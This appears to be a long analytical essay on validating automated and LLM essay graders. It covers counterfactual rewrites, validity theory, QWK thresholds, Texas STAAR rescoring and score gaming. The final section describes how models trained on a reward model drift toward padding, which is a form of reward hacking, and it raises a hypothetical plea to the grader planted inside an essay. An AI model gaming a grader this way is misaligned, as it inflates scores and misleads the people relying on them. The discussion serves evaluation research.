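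The score for one of these answers, about computer drives, rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it and fell to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened it again. About three quarters of the gain remained, so the gain probably had little to do with length. GPT-4o had also changed "ssd's" to "SSDs" and tidied up a list.

The score of another answer, about the website Digg, fell from 0.137 to 0.113 when GPT-4o shortened the answer, and then to 0.110 when GPT-4o lengthened it again. Shortening may have removed details that the second rewrite couldn't restore. If so, RATE compared a short answer with a padded version of it, not with the developed original. This could be useful for testing essay graders, which shouldn't reward padding, but a small effect in RATE wouldn't show that development has no effect on a grader's scores.

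The average effect can also hide a difference between lengthening and shortening an essay. A student deciding whether to pad a short essay needs to know the effect for short essays, which Reber and colleagues' method can estimate separately.

RATE fails when a text doesn't have the feature that the researcher wants to change. In one example, a user asked a chatbot how to fold clothes uniformly, and the chatbot asked whether they should all be the same size or perfectly square. Its question was neutral in tone, but two rewrites meant to change the sentiment turned it into a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square." A difference in score would then partly reflect how the reward model scores strange English. The same could happen if a researcher tried to remove hedges from an essay that had none.

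Someone therefore has to read a sample of the rewrites. Producing them is cheap, at roughly $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews.

### Explaining a grader by features of the text

RATE tests one feature at a time, and someone has to think of the feature first. Another approach is to measure many features of each essay and see which ones predict the grader's scores. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, did this for six automated graders, each a transformer fine-tuned to score one of two traits on one of three writing tasks. The traits were "Expression", which includes development, organisation and style, and "Conventions", which covers grammar, mechanics and usage. The tasks were for students in grades 6 and 8, with nearly 13,000 essays per task. The graders agreed well with human scores, with a QWK of about 0.78 to 0.89.

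Hemenway and Wolfe then computed 61 features of each essay, such as average sentence length and variety of vocabulary. They trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to predict each transformer's scores from these features. Before interpreting the forest, they checked how well it imitated the transformer, because a poor imitation would not explain the transformer's scores. On essays kept out of its training, the forest reproduced 81% to 95% of the variation in those scores. When they averaged the features into six familiar groups, such as cohesion and grammar, the explanation was simpler but reproduced only 33% to 57% of the variation.

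The most important feature in all six cases was "cohesion strength." Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important features. Features that matched the rubric accounted for 90% to 95% of the top features' importance for Expression, but only 12% to 18% for Conventions.

The Conventions graders may have mostly ignored conventions and relied on general signs of a good essay, but the low figure could also come from either of two problems in the study. Hemenway and Wolfe point out that their measures of grammar were crude, and one researcher decided which features matched the rubric, without independent checking.

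Feature names can also mislead. "Cohesion strength" combines word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its importance could reflect connected ideas, length or both. The second version of the phone essay, with its repeated paragraph, would probably score higher on this feature than the original, although it is worse organised.

A close imitation can also miss a serious fault that affects few essays. Suppose one essay in 200 contains a plea to the grader, and the plea adds a whole point. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, this accounts for only about

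0.005 × 0.995 × 1² ≈ 0.5%

of their variation. A forest with no feature for pleas could reproduce 99% of the variation and give no hint of the problem.

Feature-based explanations are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. They can't show that changing a feature would change the score, because a feature can predict scores without affecting them. Length, for example, would help to predict even a perfect grader's scores. To find out whether the Conventions graders reward extra sentences, a researcher would have to add sentences to the same essays and compare the scores.

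### What each remedy removes

Several methods can reduce an unwanted influence once a researcher has found it, but most can damage the score in other ways.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Hide names and messages | The effect of whatever the grader no longer receives | Context that the task needs |
| Tell the grader to ignore a feature | Sometimes part of the feature's effect | Attention to related parts of quality |
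| Correct a constant offset | Overall harshness or leniency | Accuracy on essays that had the right score |
| Subtract a fitted length effect | The average association between length and score | Credit for development |
| Train on counterfactual pairs | Sensitivity to what differs within the pairs | Sensitivity to any quality that differs too |
| Score traits separately | One trait's influence on the others | Qualities that no trait covers |

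The best remedy for the scholarship note is to hide it, because the note can't affect the score if the grader receives only the essay. Hiding is harder if the student puts the plea in her last paragraph, because somebody has to decide what to cut. A filter that deleted every appeal to the reader would spoil a letter asking a head teacher to ban phones. Hiding a student's name also leaves her dialect in the essay, where it can still affect the score.

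The easiest remedy is to tell the grader to ignore a feature, but this is unreliable. Jadhav and colleagues' graders lowered the scores of informal essays even though they were told not to. A grader that does follow the instruction "ignore confident tone" might also overlook claims that go beyond the evidence. Varying tone and evidence separately, with and without the instruction, would show whether this happens.

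A grader that scores essays too low overall needs a different correction. The model in Kucia and colleagues' study, for example, scored grammar about a point too low. The organisation can have people score a small random sample of essays, then add the average difference (human score minus automated score) to every automated score. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, a sample of 64 essays gives this average a standard error of 0.8/√64, or 0.1 points.

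This correction leaves the ranking of the essays unchanged, so it can't remove a bias against some of them. Suppose a grader scores informal essays one point too low and all others correctly. If 20% of the essays are informal, scores are 0.2 too low on average. The correction adds 0.2 to every score, which leaves the informal essays 0.8 too low and makes the rest 0.2 too high. Separate corrections for formal and informal essays could do better, but only if the human raters don't share the bias.

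Subtracting the effect of length changes the ranking, as in Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 version of a chatbot leaderboard. AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by how often a language model judge prefers their answers to a reference model's. The length-controlled version uses a regression to separate the effect of length from the effects of the chatbot and the difficulty of the question, then estimates how often the judge would prefer each chatbot if the answers were equally long.

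For essays, a similar adjustment would be

adjusted score = S − b × (L − average length)

where L is the essay's length and b is the number of points that each extra word seems to add. If b comes from ordinary essays, the adjustment takes away credit for development, as it did when it put a good long essay below a weaker short one. It would be safer to estimate b from counterfactual pairs. Suppose ordinary essays suggest 0.7 points per 100 words, but pairs that differ only in padding suggest 0.1. An essay 200 words longer than average should then lose 0.2 points, not 1.4. Even this removes only the average effect, and padding may help some essays more than others.

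Training on counterfactual pairs changes the grader itself. Both versions of an essay have the same score, so the grader learns to ignore whatever differs between them, including any difference in quality. If someone makes the pairs by deleting hedges from essays with weak evidence, the grader may learn not to penalize exaggeration. The training data should therefore also include pairs that differ in quality and have different scores.

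Retraining can also replace one bias with another. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model that the company NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including a preference for length. Using RATE, they found signs that the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and that the new model might have started to penalise complexity.

Adding more varied essays to the training data may help even if the essays aren't paired. In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li added machine-written essays for under-represented groups and found that this can reduce bias. The language models were poor at predicting a writer's race from an essay, so the benefit may not depend on imitating each group accurately.

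### How Duolingo separates the traits

The Duolingo English Test, an online exam for university applicants, scores separate traits before it combines them. Naismith, Cardwell and colleagues (2025), in *Duolingo English Test*, describe four for writing: content, coherence, vocabulary and grammar. Content features include a measure of relevance, which compares the meaning of the response with that of the question. For coherence, a language model fine-tuned on expert ratings predicts a rating from 0 to 6. Vocabulary features include the proportion of advanced words, and grammar features include how deeply phrases and clauses are nested.

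The language model can therefore affect the score only through coherence. Huang and colleagues quote the reason for this choice from a 2026 Duolingo report: scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability."

However, experts don't seem to have fixed the traits' weights in advance. Duolingo explains that a machine-learning model trained to replicate human scoring combines the features. If the human raters overvalue advanced words, the model can learn to do so too. *An Overview of Duolingo English Test Administration and Scoring* (Nydick and Lockwood, 2024) describes a weighted average at a later step, but it combines a person's grades on different tasks, not traits.

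They also describe a task that shows what separation can achieve. The test taker listens to a conversation and then summarises it in writing. As of July 2024, the summary counted toward both the writing and listening scores, but only its relevance counted toward listening. Someone who understood the conversation but spelled badly could lose marks for writing without losing any for listening.

Naismith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.85 between automated and human scores on writing tasks, close to the 0.87 between two human raters. They conclude that the program is "attending to and equally weighting the same subconstructs" as the raters. That doesn't follow, because two graders can agree closely while relying on different features that usually occur together. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) more cautiously explains that the program uses language features as clues and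 doesn't judge writing as a human rater does. But it also says that the program agrees with humans "about 85% of the time," which seems to misread the correlation as a percentage of matching scores.

Separate scoring can also leave out whatever is hard to measure. Deeply nested clauses may be evidence of good grammar, but they don't show whether an argument answers an objection. *Testing Academic Language Proficiency* (Cushing, 2025) argues that the commitment to automated scoring limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic English. ETS, which published the report, runs the rival TOEFL and so has an interest in that conclusion.

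Separate scores also tend to be less reliable, because each one uses less evidence. Naismith and colleagues tested whether each of the exam's part-scores predicted the skill it measured better than the overall score did. The overall score reduced the error in predicting a person's true writing score by 97%, compared with 93% for the writing score itself.

This is much like Kelley's paradox. The overall score is more accurate, but it partly depends on how well the person listens, speaks and reads. A university that wants to know how someone writes might reasonably prefer the slightly less accurate score that depends only on their writing.

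### Whether a language model keeps traits apart

An LLM grader could offer similar separation with much less work if it can judge each trait independently. A teacher would ask it to score each trait, then drop the scores for traits that shouldn't count.

Huang and colleagues looked for such independence inside 25 base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models had between 0.13 and 10.31 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. The researchers ran each model on 75 human-scored responses from the Taiwanese BESTEP test: 21 sets of short answers, 24 emails and 30 essays.

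The researchers first tested whether a model's internal activity contained information about quality. At each layer of the network, they fitted a regression to predict the human score, testing it each time on a response they had left out. At the best layer, the regression explained on average 43% of the variation in scores for short answers, 63% for emails and 77% for essays. The models' own scores matched the human scores less closely, with a median correlation of 0.41. The information about quality usually faded towards the last layer. A model's internal activity can apparently contain information about quality that its score does not fully reflect.

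Next, they compared the traits' directions. They found each direction from the differences in activity between good responses and copies with that trait spoiled. Llama 3.3 70B made 104 such copies of 26 responses, and two trained graders independently identified the spoiled trait every time.

For emails and essays, the traits' directions were partly distinct. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, grammar and vocabulary scored 0.49, while grammar and relevance of argument scored −0.10. For short answers, the traits weren't separate, and grammar and spelling had almost the same direction. Part of the reason may be that spoiling one trait didn't always leave the rest of the text unchanged, since one version with bad spelling had also lost some capital letters.

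Finally, they pushed the activity along these directions while the model scored a spoiled response. They calculated the model's expected score from the probability p(k) it gave to each possible score k:

expected score = Σ k × p(k)

Pushing along the matching trait's direction changed the score by only 0.0074 points more than pushing along another trait's direction, about 2% of the effect. The spelling and punctuation direction had the strongest effect overall. Pushing towards better relevance of argument had no detectable effect on the score.

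This comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the researchers measured the overall score. Suppose a model had completely separate controls for grammar and vocabulary and added the two. Raising vocabulary could then increase the total as much as raising grammar, even if the student's only problem was grammar.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence for a shared control. When they removed the component shared by all the traits' directions, pushing along what remained no longer raised the score. But when they removed only the overlap between two traits, what remained of each direction still had an effect. So the traits seem to share most, but perhaps not all, of their influence on the score. A more direct test would be to ask the model for separate grammar and vocabulary scores and see whether pushing along the grammar direction changes the grammar score more than the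 vocabulary score.

The shared control could be the model's version of the halo effect, or the model might be merging traits that human raters distinguish. Huang and colleagues couldn't tell which, because their 75 responses had only overall human scores. Human scores for each trait would let them check whether the traits correlate more strongly in the models than in people's ratings.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to the graders that schools and testing organisations use. The models were small, and each direction came from only 5 to 12 pairs of responses. The advantage was still about 2% in the seven models that agreed best with human raters, but even their correlations with those raters were below 0.8. A larger model, or one fine-tuned on trait scores, might separate the traits better.

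Schools could look for this problem without access to a model's internal activity. They could give their grader the original phone essay and the informal version, and ask for separate scores for formality and argument. If the informal version gets a lower score for argument too, dropping the formality score won't fully remove the influence of formality.

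## Checking that a grader measures writing quality

Suppose a grader judges arguments well but also adds 0.3 points for every 100 words, even if they add nothing new. The scores from this "mixed grader" depend on both quality and length. Whether it is a valid measure of writing quality depends on the meaning of "valid", which testing theorists disagree about.

### Three accounts of validity

The standard American definition of validity is "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for their proposed uses. Shepard (2016) quotes it in *Evaluating test validity* from guidelines that three professional bodies publish jointly. Messick takes a similar view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He holds that validity belongs to what people take scores to mean, not to the test itself, and that it comes in degrees.

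Messick would say that the mixed grader makes the test easier for wordy students for a reason unrelated to writing quality. But he thinks every assessment contains some irrelevant variance, so this alone doesn't disqualify the grader. It does make the scores less valid, and how much that matters depends on their use. The scores would do little harm in a class where everybody writes about 300 words, and more in a test that allows anything from 100 to 1,000.

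Messick also considers the consequences of testing, but he counts harm against the validity of scores only when it comes from a fault in the scores. If a college rejects weak writers because a sound test found them weak, the policy may be bad, but the test isn't at fault. If it rejects concise writers because the mixed grader underrated them, the harm counts against the scores' validity.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, give a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. This definition doesn't mention evidence, so a test could be valid even if nobody had studied it, or invalid despite many favourable studies, as Hathcoat (2013) explains in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*.

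The mixed grader seems to meet both conditions. Better essays get higher scores because they are better, and neither condition rules out length as a second cause. *Validity and Truth*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, includes a stricter reading. It defines a test as valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute, so the definition depends on what "measure" means. One theory the paper considers requires scores to rise with the attribute and, among people with the same amount of it, to be unrelated to anything else. The mixed grader fails that requirement because it gives a padded essay a higher score than an equally good concise one.

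They also explain why correlation is too weak a requirement. Nearly everything correlates a little with nearly everything else, so if a test measured whatever it correlated with, it would be valid for almost anything. A word counter would measure writing quality, and so, to some extent, would a count of the books a student's parents own.

The condition that the attribute must exist is hard to apply to essays. If overall quality is a set of traits weighted by whoever writes the rubric, it is more like a cost-of-living index than a temperature. Hathcoat points out that anyone who accepts this account and calls a test of written communication valid must believe that written communication is a real attribute. The account may be easier to apply to one trait at a time. For example, whether an essay answers an objection is a fact about the essay, and it can cause a grader to raise the score.

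Michael Kane's account, which Hathcoat compares with Borsboom's, treats validation as checking an argument. Whoever uses a score has to write down the claims that lead from the score to a decision, then find evidence for each. For a college that uses the phone essay to decide who needs a writing course, the claims might be:

1. The score reflects how well this essay meets the rubric.
2. The student would get a similar score on other questions of the same kind.
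3. Students with higher scores write better in their college courses.
4. Students with scores below 3 would benefit from the writing course.

The mixed grader undermines the first claim for padded or unusually concise essays. The second claim may still hold, because a student who pads one essay will probably pad the next. The third might also hold if students who write a lot in tests tend to do well at college.

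A college that only wanted a prediction could drop the first claim and still have a good argument. In Hathcoat's example, if how much coffee applicants said they drank predicted their first-year grades well enough, using it for admission could be valid on Kane's account. But a college that reports the result as an essay score can't defend the mixed grader this way, because people will think the score describes the essay.

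Kane's method also depends on someone thinking of the right claims. In Kane's own example, a test places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Kane examined seven assumptions, but according to Messick he didn't ask whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others. A similar omission could hide the mixed grader's fault. That grader adds 0.9 points for 300 extra words, which could make up for failing to answer an objection.

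Messick distinguishes between what a test measures and whether people should use it. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek goes further by considering the two concerns incompatible and objecting to calling both "validity".

For the mixed grader, at least, the dispute is partly about terminology. Messick, Borsboom and Kane would all have reason to ask whether adding empty words to an essay raises its score. But most organisations first check whether the program agrees with human raters.

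### How a word counter could pass

The usual measure of agreement is QWK. Suppose a human rater and a program both score 20 essays from 1 to 3, and the table shows how many essays got each pair of scores:

| | Program gives 1 | Program gives 2 | Program gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human gives 1** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Human gives 2** | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| **Human gives 3** | 0 | 2 | 3 |

They disagree by one point on eight essays, so the squared disagreements add up to 8. If the program had assigned the same numbers of 1s, 2s and 3s at random, we would expect 10 one-point disagreements and 2.5 two-point ones. The squares would then add up to 10 × 1 + 2.5 × 4, or 20. QWK is therefore 1 − 8/20, or 0.6.

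The same quantity can be written in terms of the correlation r between the human scores H and the grader's scores G, their averages m and their standard deviations s:

QWK = 2 × r × s(H) × s(G) / (s(H)² + s(G)² + (m(H) − m(G))²)

When the averages and standard deviations match, the right-hand side reduces to r. They match in the table, where the correlation is also 0.6. If the program had given every essay one more point, the correlation would still be 0.6, but QWK would fall to 0.3.

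A developer can easily make the averages and spreads match. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, call this a popular way of scaling automated scores and note that it maximises QWK. It also works for a program that only counts words. If L is the number of words, the program can compute

score = m(H) + s(H) × (L − m(L)) / s(L)

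Suppose a program scores essays by length alone, and human scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The program gives a 3 to an essay of average length and a 4 to one that is a standard deviation longer. Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between length and human scores in the ASAP 2.0 collection, so this program would reach a QWK of 0.71 there.

The word counter's QWK is higher than the 0.60 that the best language model in their study reached with the full rubric. The comparison slightly favors the word counter, because it uses the average and spread of the human scores, which the language model was not given. Rounding the word counter's scores to whole numbers would also lower its QWK. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, rounding adds an error with a variance of about 1/12, and QWK drops to about 0.68.

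Even so, 0.71 would satisfy the best-known standard in the field, the guidelines for automated scoring that Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed and many organisations now use. According to Casabianca and colleagues, the guidelines set a minimum QWK or correlation of 0.70, on the reasoning that at this level the program accounts for about half of the variance in human scores (0.7² is 0.49). QWK should also be less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters, and the average automated score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.

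If the human raters agreed at 0.745, as they did in PERSUADE, the unrounded word counter would fall only 0.035 short of that. The formula guarantees that its average score would match theirs exactly. So a program that gives the same score to any two texts of the same length could meet all three numerical criteria.

Williamson, Xi and Breyer intended agreement to be only one part of evaluating a scoring program. Their framework also covers whether the program suits the purpose of the test, how its scores relate to independent measures, whether the scores generalise to other tasks and test forms, and how they affect the people who take the test. Agreement is easier to report than any of these because it can be given as a number with a threshold.

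A better statistic doesn't solve the problem. Casabianca and colleagues study one that measures how well a program predicts the true human score instead of a single rating. It can reveal faults that QWK misses. For one test question, QWK was 0.86 but this statistic was 0.25 out of a possible 1. However, the true human score still includes any preference that the raters share. If human scores have a reliability of 0.745, the word counter's correlation of 0.71 with those scores becomes 0.71/√0.745, or 0.82, with the true human score, so correcting for random error makes the word counter look better.

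### When the raters share the fault

Agreement can even favour the worse of two graders. Suppose that human scores depend on quality Q, padding P and random error E:

H = 0.8Q + 0.4P + E

Here Q and P are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1, and E has a variance of 0.2, which gives H a variance of 1. A grader that measured quality perfectly and ignored padding would correlate 0.80 with the human scores. A grader that copied the raters' liking for padding (0.8Q + 0.4P) would correlate 0.89. An organisation that chose the grader that agreed more closely with the human scores would pick the second.

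Hathcoat describes a more general form of this problem with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. If we sort apples by colour, we can't find out whether colour separates the good ones from the bad ones unless we have some other way to tell which apples are good. We can taste apples, and human scores are the closest equivalent for essays. But a tired rater who skims for length is also judging by a feature that may not indicate quality.

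*Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, November 2026) depends heavily on human scores in this way. The study used 668 answers in which students of medicine and physics wrote up what they had found online about topics such as the middle ear. Seven human annotators had checked the answers against detailed criteria, such as whether the student named at least one necessary examination. The researchers averaged these judgements and divided the answers into two or three performance classes. They then ran 11 essay scoring systems, nine of which relied on a choice of eight language models, and trained a simple classifier to predict these classes from the systems' scores.

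The classifier could reproduce the classes almost perfectly from a small set of those scores, although no system was good enough alone. Scores for reasoning and content helped most, which is encouraging because a classifier that relied on grammar scores would be harder to defend. Baumartz and colleagues conclude that such a classifier can replace human raters.

They reason that if the classifier had failed, the systems' scores couldn't be valid indicators of text quality in this setting. That is plausible, but its success doesn't show that the scores are valid. Longer answers have more chances to mention a necessary examination, so length might predict the human classes fairly well. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had yet validated the human ratings. They also chose the scores by an evolutionary search with 5,000 candidate sets over 100 generations, which risks finding a combination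 that happens to suit these 668 answers. A new set of answers, including some padded ones, would be a more demanding test.

### Evidence that agreement can't supply

Comparing the grader with the rubric line by line provides useful evidence. If the rubric mentions evidence, order and errors, some part of the grader should respond to each. The word counter fails this check. For a program like e-rater, an expert can list the features and see what is missing. A prompted language model has no such list, and including the rubric in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Casabianca and colleagues argued in 2024 that generative AI therefore needs more evidence of validity than older programs do, including a record of how its users chose the prompt and whether they fine-tuned the model.

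A grader should also combine traits the way the rubric does. In Texas, an essay can earn points for ideas and for conventions such as spelling, but a 0 for ideas automatically means a 0 for conventions. A grader that scored the two independently could wrongly give an essay with no points for ideas some points for conventions, even if it judged spelling well.

Counterfactual tests give the most direct evidence of how irrelevant features affect the score, whether a researcher edits the essays by hand or uses a method such as RATE. Testing a small change to an essay for each line of the rubric would also show which parts of quality the grader can detect.

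Other measures of writing can also help check a grader. A student's essay score should correlate with a teacher's assessment of the same student's coursework, and less with things that have little to do with writing quality, such as typing speed. If the score correlates with typing speed as strongly as with coursework, the test may mostly reward students who can produce a lot of text in 25 minutes. The other measures must not reward the same irrelevant feature. Scores on two timed essays could agree very well because the same students wrote a lot both times, so an essay with a strict word limit would be a better check on the mixed grader.

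No More Marking, a company that sells writing assessments to schools, has published evidence of several of these kinds. Its judges see two pieces of writing and choose the better one. Since 2025, some judges have been AI models. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026), written by the company's director of education and its chief executive, reports that two people make the same choice about 85% of the time in creative writing, and that AI and human judges agree 82–83% of the time.

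They also followed children from one assessment to the next, and the correlations between assessments were similar whether people or AI judged the writing. In a group of Australian schools, the AI judges' results fitted the expected pattern, in which children's writing improves quickly at first and then more slowly.

This is good evidence that the AI judges aren't choosing at random, but a preference for length could produce much of the same evidence. Children probably write more as they get older, and a child who writes a lot in one assessment is likely to write a lot in the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon give a judge that measures only length as an example of something reliable but meaningless. The most informative pairs would be those in which people prefer the shorter piece. If AI judges agreed with people nearly as often on these pairs as on the rest, a preference for length couldn't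 explain most of the agreement.

Christodoulou also reads the essays on which people and AI disagree most. She finds that most of these disagreements came from a person pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. If so, the true agreement may be higher than 82–83%, and handwriting is an irrelevant feature that affects the human judges and perhaps not the AI. As an employee, she has an interest in this conclusion, but other schools could easily repeat the exercise.

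### Strict graders, lenient graders and groups of students

A grader can also be consistently harsh or lenient. Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, separated this harshness or leniency from other sources of irrelevant variance. They used short written answers, not essays, from 187 science teachers who had watched three classroom videos. One task asked what the teachers noticed about the students' ideas, and another asked how the teacher in the video responded to those ideas. Three people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning program all judged whether each answer showed the relevant skill.

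A statistical model then estimated how much the results varied between teachers, between scorers and between videos:

| Source of variance | Students' ideas | Teacher's response |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between teachers | 11.05 | 7.08 |
| Severity of the scorer | 0.25 | 6.34 |
| Scorers being stricter on some videos than on others | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Difficulty of the video | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The choice of scorer hardly affected scores on the first task, but on the second, which left more to interpretation, it affected them almost as much as who wrote the answer. On both tasks, GPT-4 was the most lenient scorer, the older program was the strictest, and the three people were in between. Five scorers are too few to estimate precisely how much scorers differ in general, but the scorer's effect was far larger on the second task.

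*AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a study that also found AI more generous on average. But the language model in Kucia and colleagues' study scored grammar about a point lower than people did, which suggests that AI is not always lenient.

Severity is less of a problem than a preference for length if the same grader scores everyone, because every score shifts by the same amount and a constant correction can fix it. Severity adds irrelevant variance when some students get a strict grader and others a lenient one, which could happen in any system that sends some essays to people and the rest to a program.

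A grader may also be harsher on some groups of students than on others. Gayed's TOEFL essays showed that comparing automated and human scores for each group may not be enough to determine this, so it is safer to also test the grader on versions of the same essay that differ only in dialect or phrasing.

Scores should also be stable. For a language model, this means checking that an essay gets much the same score on different runs and after the provider updates the model, and that the grader works about as well on new questions. A word counter would pass the first two checks perfectly, so stability, like agreement, isn't enough to show that a grader measures writing quality, though a lack of either can reveal a bad grader.

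### Rescoring in Texas

Texas has scored most written answers in its state tests, known as STAAR, by computer since December 2023. Its program isn't a generative language model. It combines features such as spelling, sentence variety and paragraphing with features related to meaning, and developers train it on human scores. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) describes how the state decides which answers need a person:

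- About 10% of answers go to human raters at random.
- Others go because the program flags them as unusual, for example if they contain many words it hasn't seen before.
- Others go because the program's confidence in its score falls in the lowest tenth.

The human score then replaces the automated one. In spring 2024, the program alone scored 72.2% of about 9.7 million reading and writing answers.

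"Confidence" here means the estimated chance that the program's score matches the final human score. An essay that both the program and the raters overrate for its length could therefore get a high confidence value and never reach a person. Texas also gives an automatic 0 to answers that are mostly repeated text, but the phone essay with one repeated paragraph would presumably not trigger that rule.

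The agency applied the thresholds from Williamson, Xi and Breyer and concluded that every question met its criteria. Many school districts were not reassured. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. Human raters did all the rescoring in 2026 and raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had originally given 58% of the raised scores, and people the other 42%.

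More automated scores than human scores went up, but this could be because the computer scored more answers. If it scored about three quarters of them, and districts were equally likely to challenge both kinds of score, then a human score was roughly twice as likely to go up as an automated one.

That doesn't show that people are worse scorers, since they get the answers that the program found unusual or difficult. We would also need to know what share of the challenged answers the computer had originally scored. If it was more than 58%, the computer's scores went up less often than human ones, and if it was less, they went up more often. Districts that distrust computer scoring may well have challenged mostly automated scores.

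Texas also doesn't lower scores after a review, as News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* explains. The 13,300 changes therefore show only where a second rater thought a score was too low, and don't show which scores were too high. A program that gave every padded essay one point too many would produce no successful appeals, but random disagreement between equally good raters would produce plenty.

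The challenged answers are not a random sample either. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that the state's school ratings depend largely on STAAR results, so districts have good reason to request a review that can't hurt them. They gain most by choosing students just below a cut-off. Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level. In 2025, before the state had finished its reviews, about 28% of challenged scores had changed. In 2026, about 21% went up. The lower figure may just mean that districts started sending in weaker cases.

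Better evidence would come from a random sample of answers that the program and ordinary human raters had scored independently. Experts could rescore the answers without knowing where each score came from, and count errors in both directions. Texas already has most of what it would need for this check, because it sends a random tenth of its answers to people. The experts could still share the raters' preferences, so the sample should include some counterfactual pairs.

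This would cost money, but much less than abandoning the program. The agency told Menchaca that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many raters and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year.

### Writing for the score

A grader that works well when an organisation first checks it may become less accurate later, even if the grader itself doesn't change. Christodoulou and Wheadon point out that if an AI rewards only long-windedness, teachers will eventually teach students to be long-winded. With the mixed grader, a student with ten minutes left could answer an objection, which might raise both quality and score by 0.3 points, or add 200 words of padding and raise her score by 0.6. Once enough students choose padding, the grader's scores measure quality less accurately than they did in the original study.

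Adapting to a grader can also help students write better. If a grader really rewards answers to objections, students who want high scores have a reason to learn to answer them. Messick wanted evidence of positive effects on teaching as well as negative ones. A school could look for both by asking people who don't know the scores to compare essays from before and after it adopted the grader. If scores have risen by half a point and the readers see no improvement, students have probably learned how to score higher without writing better.

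Retraining may help or make things worse. Texas retrains its scoring program during each test on a sample of that year's answers and human scores, so that it reflects how students currently write. If students have started to pad their essays, the new version can learn to ignore padding if the raters aren't impressed by it, but will learn to reward it if they are.

Language models trained with a reward model can adapt to a score much faster than students can. The training makes texts like the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to intend to cheat. If 300 words of padding add 0.9 points, longer texts will tend to score higher, and the training will make the model wordier.

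Even just picking the highest-scoring version of an essay makes its score less trustworthy. Suppose a developer does this with several generated versions of the phone essay, and that score and quality follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8, which would be very good for an automated grader. With 10 versions, the winner's score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, but its quality only about 1.2. With 1,000 versions, its score will be about 3.2 above average and its quality about 2.6, so the gap doubles. The winner is still better than a typical version, but its score is also the most likely to be too high.

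Training can do more damage than selection, because it can produce texts unlike any in the data used to check the grader. A correlation of 0.8 among school essays is little evidence of how the grader would score a 3,000-word essay on phone bans that makes the same three points in forty different ways.

Developers therefore need to keep checking the texts that a model writes after training, preferably with human readers or a different grader that doesn't share the first one's faults. Testing organisations should check essays by students who know how the grader works in the same way. Christodoulou has tried to think of a systematic way to get an undeserved top mark from her company's AI judges and hasn't found one. Offering a few hundred teenagers a prize for finding one would be a more convincing test.
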